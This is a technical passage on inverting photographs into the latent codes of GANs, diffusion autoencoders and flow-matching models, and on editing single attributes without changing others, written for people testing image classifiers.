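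$\mathcal{W}$ is also easier to edit than $\mathcal{Z}$. Codes in $\mathcal{Z}$ must follow a fixed distribution, so if the training photographs include no long-haired men, the mapping from codes to images has to bend around the missing combination. The distribution in $\mathcal{W}$ isn't fixed, so the extra network can undo much of this bending. Many methods give each layer its own $w$. Codes in this larger space, $\mathcal{W}+$, have 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers.

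The starting noise that DDIM inversion recovers has as many numbers as the image, and none of them has a high-level meaning. Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) blended the noise codes of two portraits in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, and the results had the composition and background colours of the originals but looked like neither person. Their own model adds a short code for the meaningful content. Text-to-image models let the tester describe the edit in words. The tester can invert the photograph and generate it again with a new prompt, or give the photograph and an instruction such as "make her smile" to a model trained for editing. Words can describe more changes than any list of attributes, but they are poorly suited to specifying small differences in degree, such as a slightly bigger smile.

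| Generator | Control offered | Fidelity to the photograph | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-driven GAN | Directions in the code, whose effects the tester has to discover | Low, and it needs a separate inversion method | Returns a similar but different face or object |
| Class-conditional model | The class label, plus unnamed directions | As for a plain GAN | Varies the whole image within a class when the tester wanted one change |
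| Attribute-conditioned encoder-decoder | A fixed list of attributes | Depends on how much the code retains | Loses detail, or lacks the attribute that matters |
| StyleGAN, $\mathcal{W}$ | Directions, applied to all layers or some | Low | Changes identity or background before any edit |
| StyleGAN, $\mathcal{W}+$ | The same, with a separate code for each layer | Moderate to good | Warps shapes after an edit |
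| Diffusion model with DDIM inversion | The starting noise | Good with many steps | Changes abruptly, with no nameable attribute |
| Diffusion autoencoder | Directions in a 512-number code | Very good | Edits poorly when the photograph is unlike the training data |
| Text-instructed editor | Anything one can describe | Varies with the method | Changes things the text did not mention |

### Finding the code by optimisation or with an encoder

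Inversion is a minimisation over codes $w$, with $x$ as the photograph:

$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\ \Delta\big(x,\,G(w)\big)$$

The measure of difference $\Delta$ usually combines pixel error with LPIPS, since pixel error alone tends to favour blurred images. LPIPS is a distance between the two images' features in a pretrained network, weighted to agree with human judgements of similarity.

The direct method is to optimise the code for each photograph. A program starts from an initial code, generates the image, measures $\Delta$, moves the code slightly in the direction that reduces $\Delta$, and repeats. This gives the most accurate reconstructions, but it is slow, and the final code can lie anywhere in the latent space.

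The alternative is to train an encoder on many photographs to output codes with a low $\Delta$. The encoder can then invert a new photograph in a single pass. The result is less accurate, but Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* that it is easier to edit. An encoder's output changes fairly smoothly with its input, so its codes stay within a compact region. Hybrid methods start the optimisation from the encoder's code.

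To preserve identity, Tov and colleagues included in $\Delta$ the similarity between original and reconstruction according to ArcFace, a face-recognition network. Their encoder therefore learned to produce reconstructions that ArcFace in particular rates as similar to the original. If the classifier being tested is ArcFace or a similar network, it may recognize the person in a reconstruction when a different model, or a friend of the person, would not.

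A third option is to adjust the generator. PTI, which Liu and colleagues used for many of their real photographs, keeps the encoder's code fixed and retrains the generator (for 350 iterations in their case) until it produces the photograph from that code. This works well, but gives every photograph its own slightly different generator. The retraining changes the learned manifold so that it passes through the photograph, and the tester has no direct evidence that the manifold around the photograph is still correct.

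Optimising the starting noise of a diffusion model in this way takes a lot of computation, because each update requires backpropagating through dozens of network evaluations. Ronai, Kulikov and Michaeli (*FlowOpt*, 2025) report that an earlier method of this kind takes about 15 minutes for one 128 by 128 pixel image, even with a small model. Most methods instead run the generation process backwards.

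### Running the diffusion process backwards

Let $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$ be the network's estimate of the noise in the partly noisy image $x_t$. Removing all of that noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat x(x_t)=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

A DDIM step mixes the estimated clean image with the estimated noise again, in the proportions of the next, slightly less noisy level:

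$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x(x_t)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Inversion has to go the other way, from a known $x_{t-1}$ to an unknown $x_t$. The difficulty is that both terms on the right depend on the network's output at $x_t$, the image we are looking for. The standard solution is to assume that the noise estimate hardly changes over one step, so that $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\approx\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1})$. The program then evaluates the network at the image it already has:

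$$x_t\approx\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat x(x_{t-1})+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1})$$

We get the code by starting from the photograph and repeating this step until the last noise level. Each step introduces a small error, and the next step starts from the slightly wrong result.

An example with a single number in place of an image shows how the errors add up. Suppose each generation step subtracts a tenth of the current value, which multiplies it by 0.9. The exact inverse divides by 0.9, but the approximate inverse adds a tenth of the current value, which multiplies it by 1.1. One approximate inversion step followed by one generation step therefore multiplies the number by 0.99. After ten inversion steps and ten generation steps, a starting value of 1 becomes about 0.904. With 100 steps each way, each a tenth of the size, it becomes about 0.990.

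Real models also reconstruct images more accurately with more steps. Preechakul and colleagues encoded and decoded faces with a DDIM model and measured SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The score was 0.600 with 10 steps, 0.878 with 50 and 0.917 with 100.

The program can also solve the step properly by using its first answer for $x_t$ to evaluate the network again, getting a better answer, and repeating. In the toy case, the successive answers are 1.1, 1.11 and 1.111, which approach the exact value of 1/0.9. This method is called fixed-point inversion because it looks for a value that the calculation returns unchanged.

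### Why the most accurate code can be the hardest to edit

An accurate reconstruction is only useful to a tester if edits to the code also work properly. Tov and colleagues demonstrated this with a generated picture of a car, for which they had the original code in $\mathcal{W}$. They inverted the picture to get a second code in $\mathcal{W}+$ that gave almost the same image, then applied the same edits to both codes. The edits to the original code produced normal cars, while the edits to the second code warped the car's shape.

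$\mathcal{W}+$ reproduces photographs better because it has 18 times as many numbers to adjust, but it edits them worse because most of its codes are unlike anything the generator received in training. The 18 layers can receive different codes, and each code can take values that the mapping network would never output. (Papers also use "$\mathcal{W}+$" for spaces with only one of these freedoms, so Tov and colleagues use a more precise notation.) The optimiser can use both freedoms to match the photograph, but the generator was never trained to produce sensible images from the resulting code, let alone from an edited version of it.

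Measurements from the original StyleGAN support this explanation. Karras and colleagues generated images with different codes at different layers and computed the FID, where lower is better. For a generator trained with mixtures of two codes in 90% of its images, the score was 4.40 with one code, 5.11 with two and 9.03 with four. An inversion in $\mathcal{W}+$ may use 18 codes. The codes in this test all came from the mapping network, so the mismatch between them was enough to make the images less realistic.

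To control the trade-off, Tov and colleagues built an encoder called e4e, whose codes stay near $\mathcal{W}$. It outputs one code for all layers and an offset for each layer after the first, and its training penalises large offsets. A discriminator trained on real codes from the mapping network also penalises codes that don't resemble them. In a baseline encoder without these penalties, codes for faces varied between layers by 325 on average, compared with 20 in e4e. However, e4e reproduced faces and horses less faithfully, with LPIPS rising from 0.17 to 0.23 for faces and from 0.36 to 0.45 for horses. For cars it stayed at 0.32. In one example, the baseline kept a white horse's saddle but gave the horse an unrealistic head, while e4e lost the saddle but produced a realistic head.

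Tov and colleagues then showed pairs of edited images to 87 people and asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose e4e for 86% of the faces, 82% of the cars and 87% of the horses. However, the baseline had the better FID score for edited faces, 62 against 81 for e4e. Tov and colleagues attribute such conflicts to FID also being sensitive to lost fidelity, so the score alone is not enough to choose an inversion method. The human result is convincing evidence that e4e's edits look more realistic, but it doesn't show whether only the intended attribute changed, because nobody asked the participants about that.

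In another test, which a tester could copy, they encoded a photograph, edited the code, generated an image from it, encoded that image, and undid the edit. With a perfect encoder, this returns the original code. After adding and removing a smile, the baseline's codes ended 48 units from where they started, and e4e's ended 20 units away. Part of the gap may only reflect scale, because the baseline spreads its codes over larger distances.

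When Tov and colleagues gradually moved a code from the baseline's code to e4e's, the reconstruction became steadily less faithful and the edits more realistic. The best trade-off depends on the test. In a face recognition test, a small loss of fidelity may change who the picture shows, but a test of whether a detector finds cars can tolerate a slightly different car.

### Diffusion autoencoders

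The diffusion autoencoder of Preechakul and colleagues eases the trade-off by splitting the photograph's information between two codes. An encoder compresses the photograph into a semantic code of 512 numbers, which a DDIM receives as an extra input at every denoising step. Running the DDIM backwards from the photograph, with the same semantic code as an input, gives the starting noise, called the stochastic code. The encoder and the denoising network learn together to predict the noise in noisy photographs, so the encoder learns to supply whatever information helps most with that task.

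When a face's semantic code was kept and the stochastic code was replaced with new random noise, the hair strands, skin detail, eyes and mouth varied slightly, but the overall appearance stayed the same. A new semantic code produced a completely different person. A tester can therefore edit a photograph by moving its semantic code along an editing direction, and keep details such as the background by leaving the stochastic code unchanged.

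To compare reconstructions, they trained on one collection of faces (FFHQ) and tested on 30,000 images from another (CelebA-HQ):

| Model | Numbers in the code | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, $\mathcal{W}$ | 512 | 0.677 | 0.168 |
| StyleGAN2, $\mathcal{W}+$ | 7,168 | 0.827 | 0.114 |
| DDIM, 100 steps | 49,152 | 0.917 | 0.063 |
| Diffusion autoencoder, semantic code with random noise | 512 | 0.677 | 0.073 |
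| Diffusion autoencoder, both codes, 100 steps | 49,664 | 0.991 | 0.011 |

StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, produced images of 256 by 256 pixels here, which need only 14 layer codes. The semantic code alone is as long as a code in $\mathcal{W}$ and gives images with the same SSIM, but they are perceptually much closer to the photographs. The semantic code also makes the reversal more accurate. The autoencoder with 20 steps beat plain DDIM with 100, probably because the noise estimate changes less from step to step when the network has a good description of the image. The comparison with StyleGAN2 is slightly uneven, since the diffusion models worked directly at 128 by 128 pixels while the StyleGAN2 images were shrunk to that size. NVAE, a large VAE with several levels of codes, had an even lower LPIPS of 0.001, but its code has six million numbers.

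To test interpolation, the researchers encoded two portraits and decoded a series of blends between their codes. StyleGAN2's images changed smoothly from one face to the other, but the faces at the two ends did not resemble the photographs. DDIM's end images matched the photographs, but the images between them changed abruptly. The diffusion autoencoder matched the photographs and changed head pose, background and facial features gradually. A measurement on 200 pairs of faces confirmed that its transitions were smoother than DDIM's, but the comparison with StyleGAN2 relies on looking at the pictures.

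Accurate reconstruction can hide the fact that a photograph is outside the model's range. When Preechakul and colleagues gave a picture of a horse to a diffusion autoencoder trained only on faces, it still reconstructed the picture well. The stochastic code had stored what the semantic code could not represent, and traces of the horse were visible in it, though it should have looked like plain noise. The researchers warn that the codes of such images no longer support interpolation. A StyleGAN trained on faces would visibly fail to reconstruct the horse, but with a diffusion autoencoder the tester has to inspect the noise to detect the problem.

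### Flow-matching models and text edits

Many recent text-to-image models, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, use flow matching in place of the older diffusion formulation. In its most common form, rectified flow, training mixes the photograph and the noise along a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,\epsilon$, and the network learns the velocity $u$ that leads from one to the other. Generation starts at the noise and takes steps of size $h$ against the velocity:

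$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\,u(x_t,t)$$

If the paths were straight, the velocity would be the same at both ends of a step and simple reversal would be exact. But the learned paths curve because the network averages over many pairs of photographs and noise and also makes errors, as Kim, Yoon and Hong (2026) explain in *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness*. *Delta Rectified Flow Sampling for Text-to-Image Editing* (2025) compares simple reversal in Stable Diffusion 3 with DDIM inversion in the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and finds a clearly larger reconstruction error for the flow model at every step. This shows that a newer model can be worse at reconstructing the photograph, but it doesn't prove that flows are harder to invert in general, because the two models differ in more than the type of path.

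Kim and colleagues found that fixed-point inversion doesn't fully solve the problem, because a step in a flow model can have several approximate solutions. When they started the calculation from 16 different points, the answers all nearly satisfied the equation but were far apart. Their method, SelFix, steers the calculation towards the solution that keeps the path straightest. They compared it with other methods on PIE-Bench, a collection of images with editing tasks, using FLUX.1-dev. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel error where higher is better. The last column covers only the background, which the edit should not change.

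| Inversion method | PSNR of the unedited reconstruction | PSNR of the background after a text edit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reversal | 19.54 | 18.38 |
| RF-Solver | 21.31 | 19.65 |
| FireFlow | 26.98 | 18.33 |
| ReNoise | 22.97 | 18.64 |
| AIDI | 23.00 | 18.90 |
| Plain fixed-point iteration | 15.05 | 18.51 |
| SelFix | 28.29 | 19.79 |

Reconstruction scores differ by 13 points between the best and worst methods, but background preservation scores differ by less than 1.5. FireFlow reconstructs far better than simple reversal but preserves the background no better. The two columns come from separate experiments, so no single row is strong evidence. Still, inversion error seems to explain only a small part of the unwanted change. Most of that change apparently arises when the model generates again from the same noise with a different prompt. *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion*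 (2026) corrects the velocity and improves background preservation only slightly, which is consistent with this explanation.

A PSNR of 20 corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the full brightness range, so in these edits the background, which should not have changed, is off by 10% to 12%, or 26 to 31 levels out of 255. In the first section, a change of only 4 levels, chosen by an attacker, made VGG-19 misclassify the robin. The background errors are much less harmful per level because nobody chose them, but a tester cannot assume that they have no effect.

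Other methods attack the accumulation of errors directly. *DirectEdit* (2026) stores every intermediate image of the backward run and returns to the stored version after each reconstruction step. The reconstruction is then accurate, but it depends on the stored images as well as the starting noise, so it says little about the quality of the noise as a code. Ronai and colleagues treat the whole generation process $F$ as a black box and correct the starting noise $z$ by the error in the final image:

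$$z \leftarrow z-\eta\,\big(F(z)-x\big)$$

This needs no gradients, and errors cannot build up unnoticed because each round compares the end result with the photograph. It converges only if the step size $\eta$ is small enough, and they used 0.0025 for FLUX. FLUX is a latent model, so $x$ here is the photograph's VAE code. Compressing and decompressing the photograph adds an error that no choice of noise can remove, so every method on such a model has at least this much error.

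Fidelity and editing conflict in flow models too. According to *Prompt-Guided Dual Latent Steering for Inversion Problems* (2025), RF-Inversion adds a term to the velocity that pulls harder on points far from typical data, which keeps the image realistic and editable. e4e does something similar for StyleGAN.

None of these figures covers editors trained to follow instructions, which take the photograph as an input and need no inversion. Such an editor may preserve the background better or worse than FLUX.1-dev with a new prompt. To find out, a tester has to edit their own photographs and measure how much the regions that the instruction did not mention change.

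### Classifying the unedited reconstruction

With any generator, the tester should run the target classifier on the photograph, then on the unedited reconstruction, and then on edited versions. Running it on the unedited reconstruction is a control that separates failures caused by encoding from those caused by the edit. Suppose a classifier gets 960 of 1,000 photographs right but only 900 of their reconstructions, and 780 of those 900 remain right after an edit adds a smile. The smile then causes 120 failures in 900. Without the control, the tester could attribute as many as 180 failures in 960 to the smile.

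Published comparisons often mix the two causes. Preechakul and colleagues used ArcFace to measure how similar a face remained to the original photograph after an edit that made the hair wavy. The average similarity, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.85 for StyleGAN2 with codes in $\mathcal{W}$ and 0.98 for the diffusion autoencoder. They attribute part of the difference to StyleGAN2's poor inversion, but the size of that part is unclear because they compared the edited face with the photograph, not with the unedited reconstruction.

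A reconstruction has to be checked with the target classifier as well as by eye. In another experiment, Preechakul and colleagues trained a network to tell real photographs from faces edited with their autoencoder. The network was right 99.5% of the time when the autoencoder used 100 steps and 92% of the time when it used 500, although the faces looked highly realistic to people. The generated images evidently contain traces that a network can detect. A target classifier was not trained to detect these traces, but they may still change its answer.

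The tester should record the classifier's scores as well as its labels, because encoding can lower a score without changing the label. Suppose the score for the correct person falls from 0.95 on the original photograph to 0.60 on the reconstruction and 0.45 with a smile added. The label may change only when the smile is added, but encoding caused 0.35 of the 0.50 drop, so measuring the smile's effect from 0.60 is fairer.

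For a latent diffusion or flow model, a useful extra test is to encode and decode the photograph with the VAE alone. A failure in this test comes from the VAE, so a better inversion method won't fix it. The control and the edit must also use the same random inputs. StyleGAN, for example, adds random noise at every layer to place individual hairs and freckles, so if the noise changes along with the smile, two things have changed. With an instruction-driven editor, the closest equivalent to the control is an instruction to leave the picture unchanged, although the editor may treat that request differently from a real edit.

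Photographs that fail the control run should not count as failures of the edit, but a study should report how many it excluded from each group. A generator reproduces common faces better than rare ones, as the headscarf example showed, so discarding bad reconstructions can remove the people on whom the classifier has been tested least. Passing the control run does not guarantee that the edit will work as intended, as the tilted line in the last section showed.

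## Changing one attribute, and why others change with it

An edit often changes more than the intended attribute, so a classifier that gets the unedited reconstruction right may fail on the edited picture for a reason the tester did not intend. Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, measured this on faces from PGGAN, a GAN that came shortly before StyleGAN. They scored the faces with an attribute classifier, a separate network that rates a face for traits such as glasses or age. A standard edit for adding glasses raised the average glasses score by 0.39, but it also raised the "male" score by 0.34 and lowered the "young" score by 0.29. If a face-recognition model fails on these pictures, the cause may be the change in apparent gender or age rather than the glasses.

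### Fitting a direction to labelled faces

The glasses edit came from InterFaceGAN, a method for finding editing directions in a GAN that has already finished training. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) introduced it, and it works as follows:

1. Draw random codes and generate an image from each. The original study made 500,000 images, partly because PGGAN rarely produces a face with glasses.
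2. Run an attribute classifier on every image and attach its answer to the code.
3. Fit a flat boundary that separates the codes of faces with the attribute from the codes of faces without it. The study used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin on either side. It fitted the boundary to 70% of the selected codes and checked it on the other 30%.
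4. Take the unit vector at right angles to the boundary (its normal) as the editing direction $d$, and edit a face by moving its code along $d$.

The codes have 512 numbers, so the boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in a plane. The journal version, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), models the score $s$ of an attribute as proportional to the code's distance from this hyperplane:

$$s(G(z))\approx c\,(d^{\top}z+b)$$

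Here $b$ sets the position of the hyperplane and $c>0$ is the rate at which the score changes with distance. A step of length $\lambda$ along $d$ raises the score by $c\lambda$. A step parallel to the hyperplane leaves the score unchanged, so moving along the normal changes the attribute fastest.

The model works best for short edits. *Transforming the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing* (2021) applied InterFaceGAN to age and gender and found that the edited faces got worse as their codes moved further from the boundary. The decline was faster in $\mathcal{W}+$ than in $\mathcal{W}$.

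Each fit uses the labels of only one attribute. If older faces are more common on the glasses side of the boundary, the normal can point partly towards old age, and the fit does not penalize this.

### Directions without labels, single channels and text prompts

Other methods need no attribute labels. GANSpace, by Härkönen and colleagues (2020), uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which features inside the generator vary most, then looks for the latent directions that produce the same variation. SeFa, by Shen and Zhou (2021), does not generate images. If an early layer multiplies the code by a matrix $A$, a step $d$ changes that layer's output by $Ad$, and the unit steps with the largest effect are the leading eigenvectors of $A^{\top}A$. Both methods rank directions by the size of the change they produce, so a person has to look at edited images to name what each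 direction does. Doubinsky and colleagues point out that the attribute the tester wants may not be among them.

StyleSpace (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2021) edits individual channels of StyleGAN, the settings that each scale one feature map. It uses a segmentation network to find channels that affect only one region, such as the mouth or the hair. A channel that affects only the lips can add lipstick without making the face older. Ageing, however, changes the whole face. In a comparison in *SC2GAN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), StyleSpace and GANSpace changed few unwanted attributes but made only very small changes to attributes that involve the whole face. StyleSpace could not make a face much more feminine, and GANSpace could hardly make one older.

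With a text-driven editor, the tester types "an old woman" or "make her older" and does not have to fit a direction, but also cannot use the corrections described below, which all operate on a vector. If the model adds glasses to the old woman, the tester can add "without glasses" to the prompt and generate the image again. Text prompts also change things they do not mention, such as the backgrounds in the FLUX.1-dev edits of the previous section.

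### Attributes that occur together in the training photographs

One cause of entanglement is that a generator learns how often attributes occur together. Chen and colleagues studied this in 500,000 faces generated by StyleGAN2 and in the photographs it was trained on, the FFHQ face collection. For each set, they computed the tetrachoric correlation between every pair of attributes. This measure treats two yes-or-no labels as cut-offs on two continuous quantities and estimates how strongly those quantities are related. Glasses and age had a substantial correlation in both sets.

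For each attribute, they also averaged the 1,000 generated faces that an attribute classifier rated most confidently. The averages showed the links between attributes, and men with lipstick and women with beards were scarce. Because of such links, most codes for old faces produce faces with glasses, so an edit that moves a young face without glasses towards those codes will probably add glasses too.

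Smiles have a similar link with gender. In *GANalyzer*, Pourramezan Fard, Mahoor and colleagues (2023) generated 100,000 faces with StyleGAN3, and an expression classifier labelled more than 77% of them happy and about 3% angry. Fewer than 1% were angry women. In a second sample of 10,000 faces, 51.2% were women and 50.2% were happy women, so about 98% of the women were smiling, compared with about 76% of the men. A direction from unsmiling to smiling faces would therefore also tend to lead from men to women.

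To see such links quickly, they averaged the latent codes of all faces with one attribute and generated an image from the average. The image for "angry" looked like a man, and the image for "old" looked like an angry man with glasses. A tester can run the same check before fitting any direction.

The absence of some attribute combinations from the training data also warps the latent space, and StyleGAN's $\mathcal{W}$ space partly undoes this. Karras and colleagues note that artificial datasets for studying the problem usually hide it because they contain every combination of attributes equally often.

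Some attributes change together because they are physically linked. A smile lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes, and would look fake without these changes. *Towards Disentangling Latent Space for Unsupervised Semantic Face Editing* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of ageing, which turns hair grey. If a model had separate settings for age and hair colour, both would change hair colour. Whether grey hair counts as an unwanted change depends on what the tester means by "older", which the tester should decide before measuring anything.

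### How an unbalanced sample tilts the direction

The sample of codes used for the fit can cause entanglement even if the generator makes every combination equally well. Suppose that a code has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a face with glasses and −1 for a face without, and the second is 1 for an old face and −1 for a young one. The sample contains 1,000 faces:

| | Old | Young |
|---|---|---|
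| Glasses | 400 | 100 |
| No glasses | 100 | 400 |

A simple way to find a direction is to subtract the average code of the faces without glasses from the average code of the faces with glasses. These averages are $(-1,-0.6)$ and $(1,0.6)$, so the direction is $(2,1.2)$. Moving a face one unit towards glasses also moves it 0.6 units towards old age, even though this latent space has a separate number for each attribute. If every cell had 250 faces, the averages would be $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and the direction would change only the glasses.

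An SVM with a narrow margin would find the correct direction from either sample, because the first number alone separates the two groups perfectly. Real codes do not separate so cleanly. As the SVM's margin widens, its direction gets closer to the difference between the two groups' averages, and the sample's imbalance affects it more.

Doubinsky and colleagues propose balancing the sample. They considered 16 combinations of four attributes (glasses, gender, smile and age). They generated a million faces with PGGAN and discarded those that the attribute classifier scored with a confidence below 0.9. They then repeatedly picked a combination at random and drew a code with that combination, until they had 1,000 codes. For the direction, they used the difference between the average codes with and without the wanted attribute. On balanced samples, this direction caused less entanglement than one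 from an SVM and had nearly the same effect on the wanted attribute.

Balancing works only while there are enough codes with rare attribute combinations to draw from. When the sample grew to 10,000 codes, some combinations ran out and entanglement rose again. Drawing the rare codes more than once reduced the problem. Generating more faces would be cleaner, but a combination that occurs in one face in 10,000 requires about 10,000 new images for each additional code.

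Chen and colleagues are less optimistic about balanced sampling. When they tried it on StyleGAN2, it removed some of the entanglement, but the resulting direction also made the edited face unnaturally dark. They attribute this to the generator having been trained on few examples of the rare combinations, so the direction leads to latent codes that produce poor images. They base this objection on an example rather than a measured rate. It is still compatible with the other study's good results, because a classifier that scores glasses, gender, smile and age can miss a change in brightness.

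### Why the images alone cannot identify the factors

It may seem that a better training method could learn a code in which each number controls one attribute, without any labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the images alone cannot guarantee this. Their theorem concerns a code $z$ of two or more numbers that are statistically independent and have a joint density. For any such code there are infinitely many invertible functions $h$ for which $h(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, yet every number in $h(z)$ depends on every number in $z$:

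$$\frac{\partial h_i(z)}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

A code of two standard normal numbers shows how this can happen. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A cloud of random codes from this distribution is round, so turning it by any angle leaves it looking the same. Suppose that in a generator $G$, $z_1$ controls the smile and $z_2$ controls age. Turn the code by 45 degrees:

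$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The new numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal. A second generator, $G'$, turns $u$ back into $z$ and then applies $G$. Given random codes, $G$ and $G'$ produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no collection of photographs, however large, contains evidence for $G$ over $G'$. But in $G'$, raising $u_1$ by 1 raises both $z_1$ and $z_2$ by about 0.71, so the face smiles more and gets older.

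The same construction works for codes that are not normally distributed. It replaces each number with its percentile, converts the percentile into the corresponding value of a normal distribution, rotates the resulting values, and converts them back to the original distribution. The rotation only has to mix all the numbers.

A training method may still produce $G$ more often than $G'$, but the theorem implies that any such difference comes from the network's design or the form of its loss, not from the images. Labels remove the ambiguity, because a tester who knows which faces smile can tell $G$ from $G'$. InterFaceGAN gets this information from an attribute classifier, and GANSpace gets it from the person who names the directions afterwards.

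The theorem also assumes that the true factors are independent, but wearing glasses is correlated with age. When two attributes are correlated, a method that forces the numbers in its code to be independent can't give each attribute its own number, so it must mix the attributes to some extent.

### Separate factors or sharp images

In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a VAE whose training encourages separate factors in their attack. One way to encourage this separation is $\beta$-VAE, which takes the usual VAE penalty on codes that stray from a standard normal distribution and multiplies it by a number $\beta$ greater than 1. This tends to separate the factors better, but it also limits how much information the code can hold about each picture, which blurs the reconstructions.

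Wang and colleagues instead added a penalty on the total correlation, which measures how far the numbers in the code are from being independent:

$$TC(z)=KL\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of the codes of all training images, $q(z_j)$ is the distribution of the code's $j$-th number alone, and $KL$ measures the difference between two distributions. The total correlation is zero only if the numbers are independent. A second addition was a classifier trained to recognise the digit from its code, while the encoder was trained to prevent this. The code should then describe how someone wrote the digit and contain as little information as possible about which digit it is.

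To sharpen the pictures, they used what they call the booster. They trained a GAN on the same data and compared originals with reconstructions using its discriminator's features instead of pixels.

On MNIST, the code had 20 numbers, of which 11 were selected because they had a recognisable meaning, such as line thickness, rotation or the bend in the horizontal stroke of a 7. The attack changes one number by random amounts within a range and widens the range until enough of the changes fool the target classifier. By default, at least 10% had to fool it, and the edited digit had to have an SSIM of at least 52 out of 100 with the original. Under the 10% requirement, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of images when it could change only one particular number, and on all of them when it could choose which number to change. The target classifier, a small network called LeNet, was 99.1% accurate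 on unaltered digits.

For comparison, they changed the whole code at random. This attack never met the 10% requirement. It is a simplified stand-in for the earlier GAN attack by Zhao and colleagues, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how the two published methods would rank.

The average structural similarity between original and edited images, again out of 100, shows the effect of the booster and a much larger effect of the kind of image:

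| Edit | MNIST digits | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|
| Random change to the whole code | 77.20 | 17.45 |
| One factor, without the booster | 81.85 | 30.86 |
| One factor, with the booster | 84.32 | 32.34 |

A code of twenty numbers was too small for faces, so Wang and colleagues trained two linked VAEs, one on ordinary faces and one on faces with the target attribute, such as a smile, and used 256 feature maps of 64 by 64 as the code. That is over a million numbers for a picture with 12,288 pixel values, so the code no longer compresses the image. The method also needs photographs sorted by attribute, so it depends on labels again. Even so, the average similarity for faces stayed far below the default threshold of 52.

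These results show that the attack works on digits, but they give only indirect evidence that its factors are separate. The similarity score measures how much the whole picture changed, so it would penalise a rotation even if the digit stayed the same in every other way. Wang and colleagues show in pictures that single factors have recognisable effects, but their tables do not report how much each edit changed the other attributes. No human raters checked whether the edited digits kept their labels, either. A 7 with a sufficiently altered stroke may have become a 1, and classifying it as a 1 would then be correct.

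A change to one factor that fooled LeNet on a single image also fooled it on about 30% of other images of the same digit. This is useful to testers because an edit that causes failures on many images suggests a general weakness in the model, rather than a failure that depends on something odd about one image.

### Projecting out the unwanted attribute

If a smile direction also changes age, we can correct it by removing the part that points towards old age. InterFaceGAN includes this correction as "conditional manipulation". Let $d_1$ be the unit direction for the smile, $d_2$ the unit direction for age, and $\rho=d_1^{\top}d_2$ the cosine of the angle between them. Under the linear model of the score, a step of length $\lambda$ along $d_1$ changes the age score by $c_2\lambda\rho$, where $c_2$ is the rate for age. With $\rho=0.6$, a step along the smile direction raises the age score 60%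 as much as an equally long step along the age direction.

Subtracting the shared part and rescaling the result to length 1 gives

$$d'=\frac{d_1-\rho\,d_2}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

A step along $d'$ no longer changes the age score, because $d_2^{\top}d'=0$. The effect on the smile also shrinks, since

$$d_1^{\top}d'=\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

When the cosine is 0.6, each step keeps $\sqrt{1-0.36}=0.8$ of its effect on the smile. When it is 0.95, each step keeps only 0.31, so the edit has to travel about three times as far for the same smile:

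| Cosine between the directions | Effect kept per step | Distance for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 |

A longer move is more likely to end at a code that the generator handles badly. It also lets any attribute that the tester did not project out change more. Chen and colleagues observe that when attributes are strongly correlated, the adjusted direction often barely changes the target attribute, because the projection has removed most of the target's direction along with the unwanted attribute's.

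The calculation is exact only for the linear model with correctly fitted directions. In the example with 1,000 faces, the fitted direction for glasses was $(2,1.2)$, and the same method gives $(1.2,2)$ for age. The cosine between them is 0.88, although the true directions are at right angles. Projecting the age direction out of the glasses direction leaves a multiple of $(2,-1.2)$. Adding glasses now makes the face younger by as much as it made the face older before, because the projection keeps the fitted age score constant and that score partly measures glasses.

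Real measurements lie between this failure and the ideal. Doubinsky and colleagues compared three versions of the glasses direction for PGGAN. They moved 2,000 codes by the same distance along each and recorded the average change in every score:

| Glasses direction | Glasses | Male | Smile | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | +0.39 | +0.34 | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| InterFaceGAN with projection | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
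| Balanced sample, no projection | +0.32 | +0.07 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

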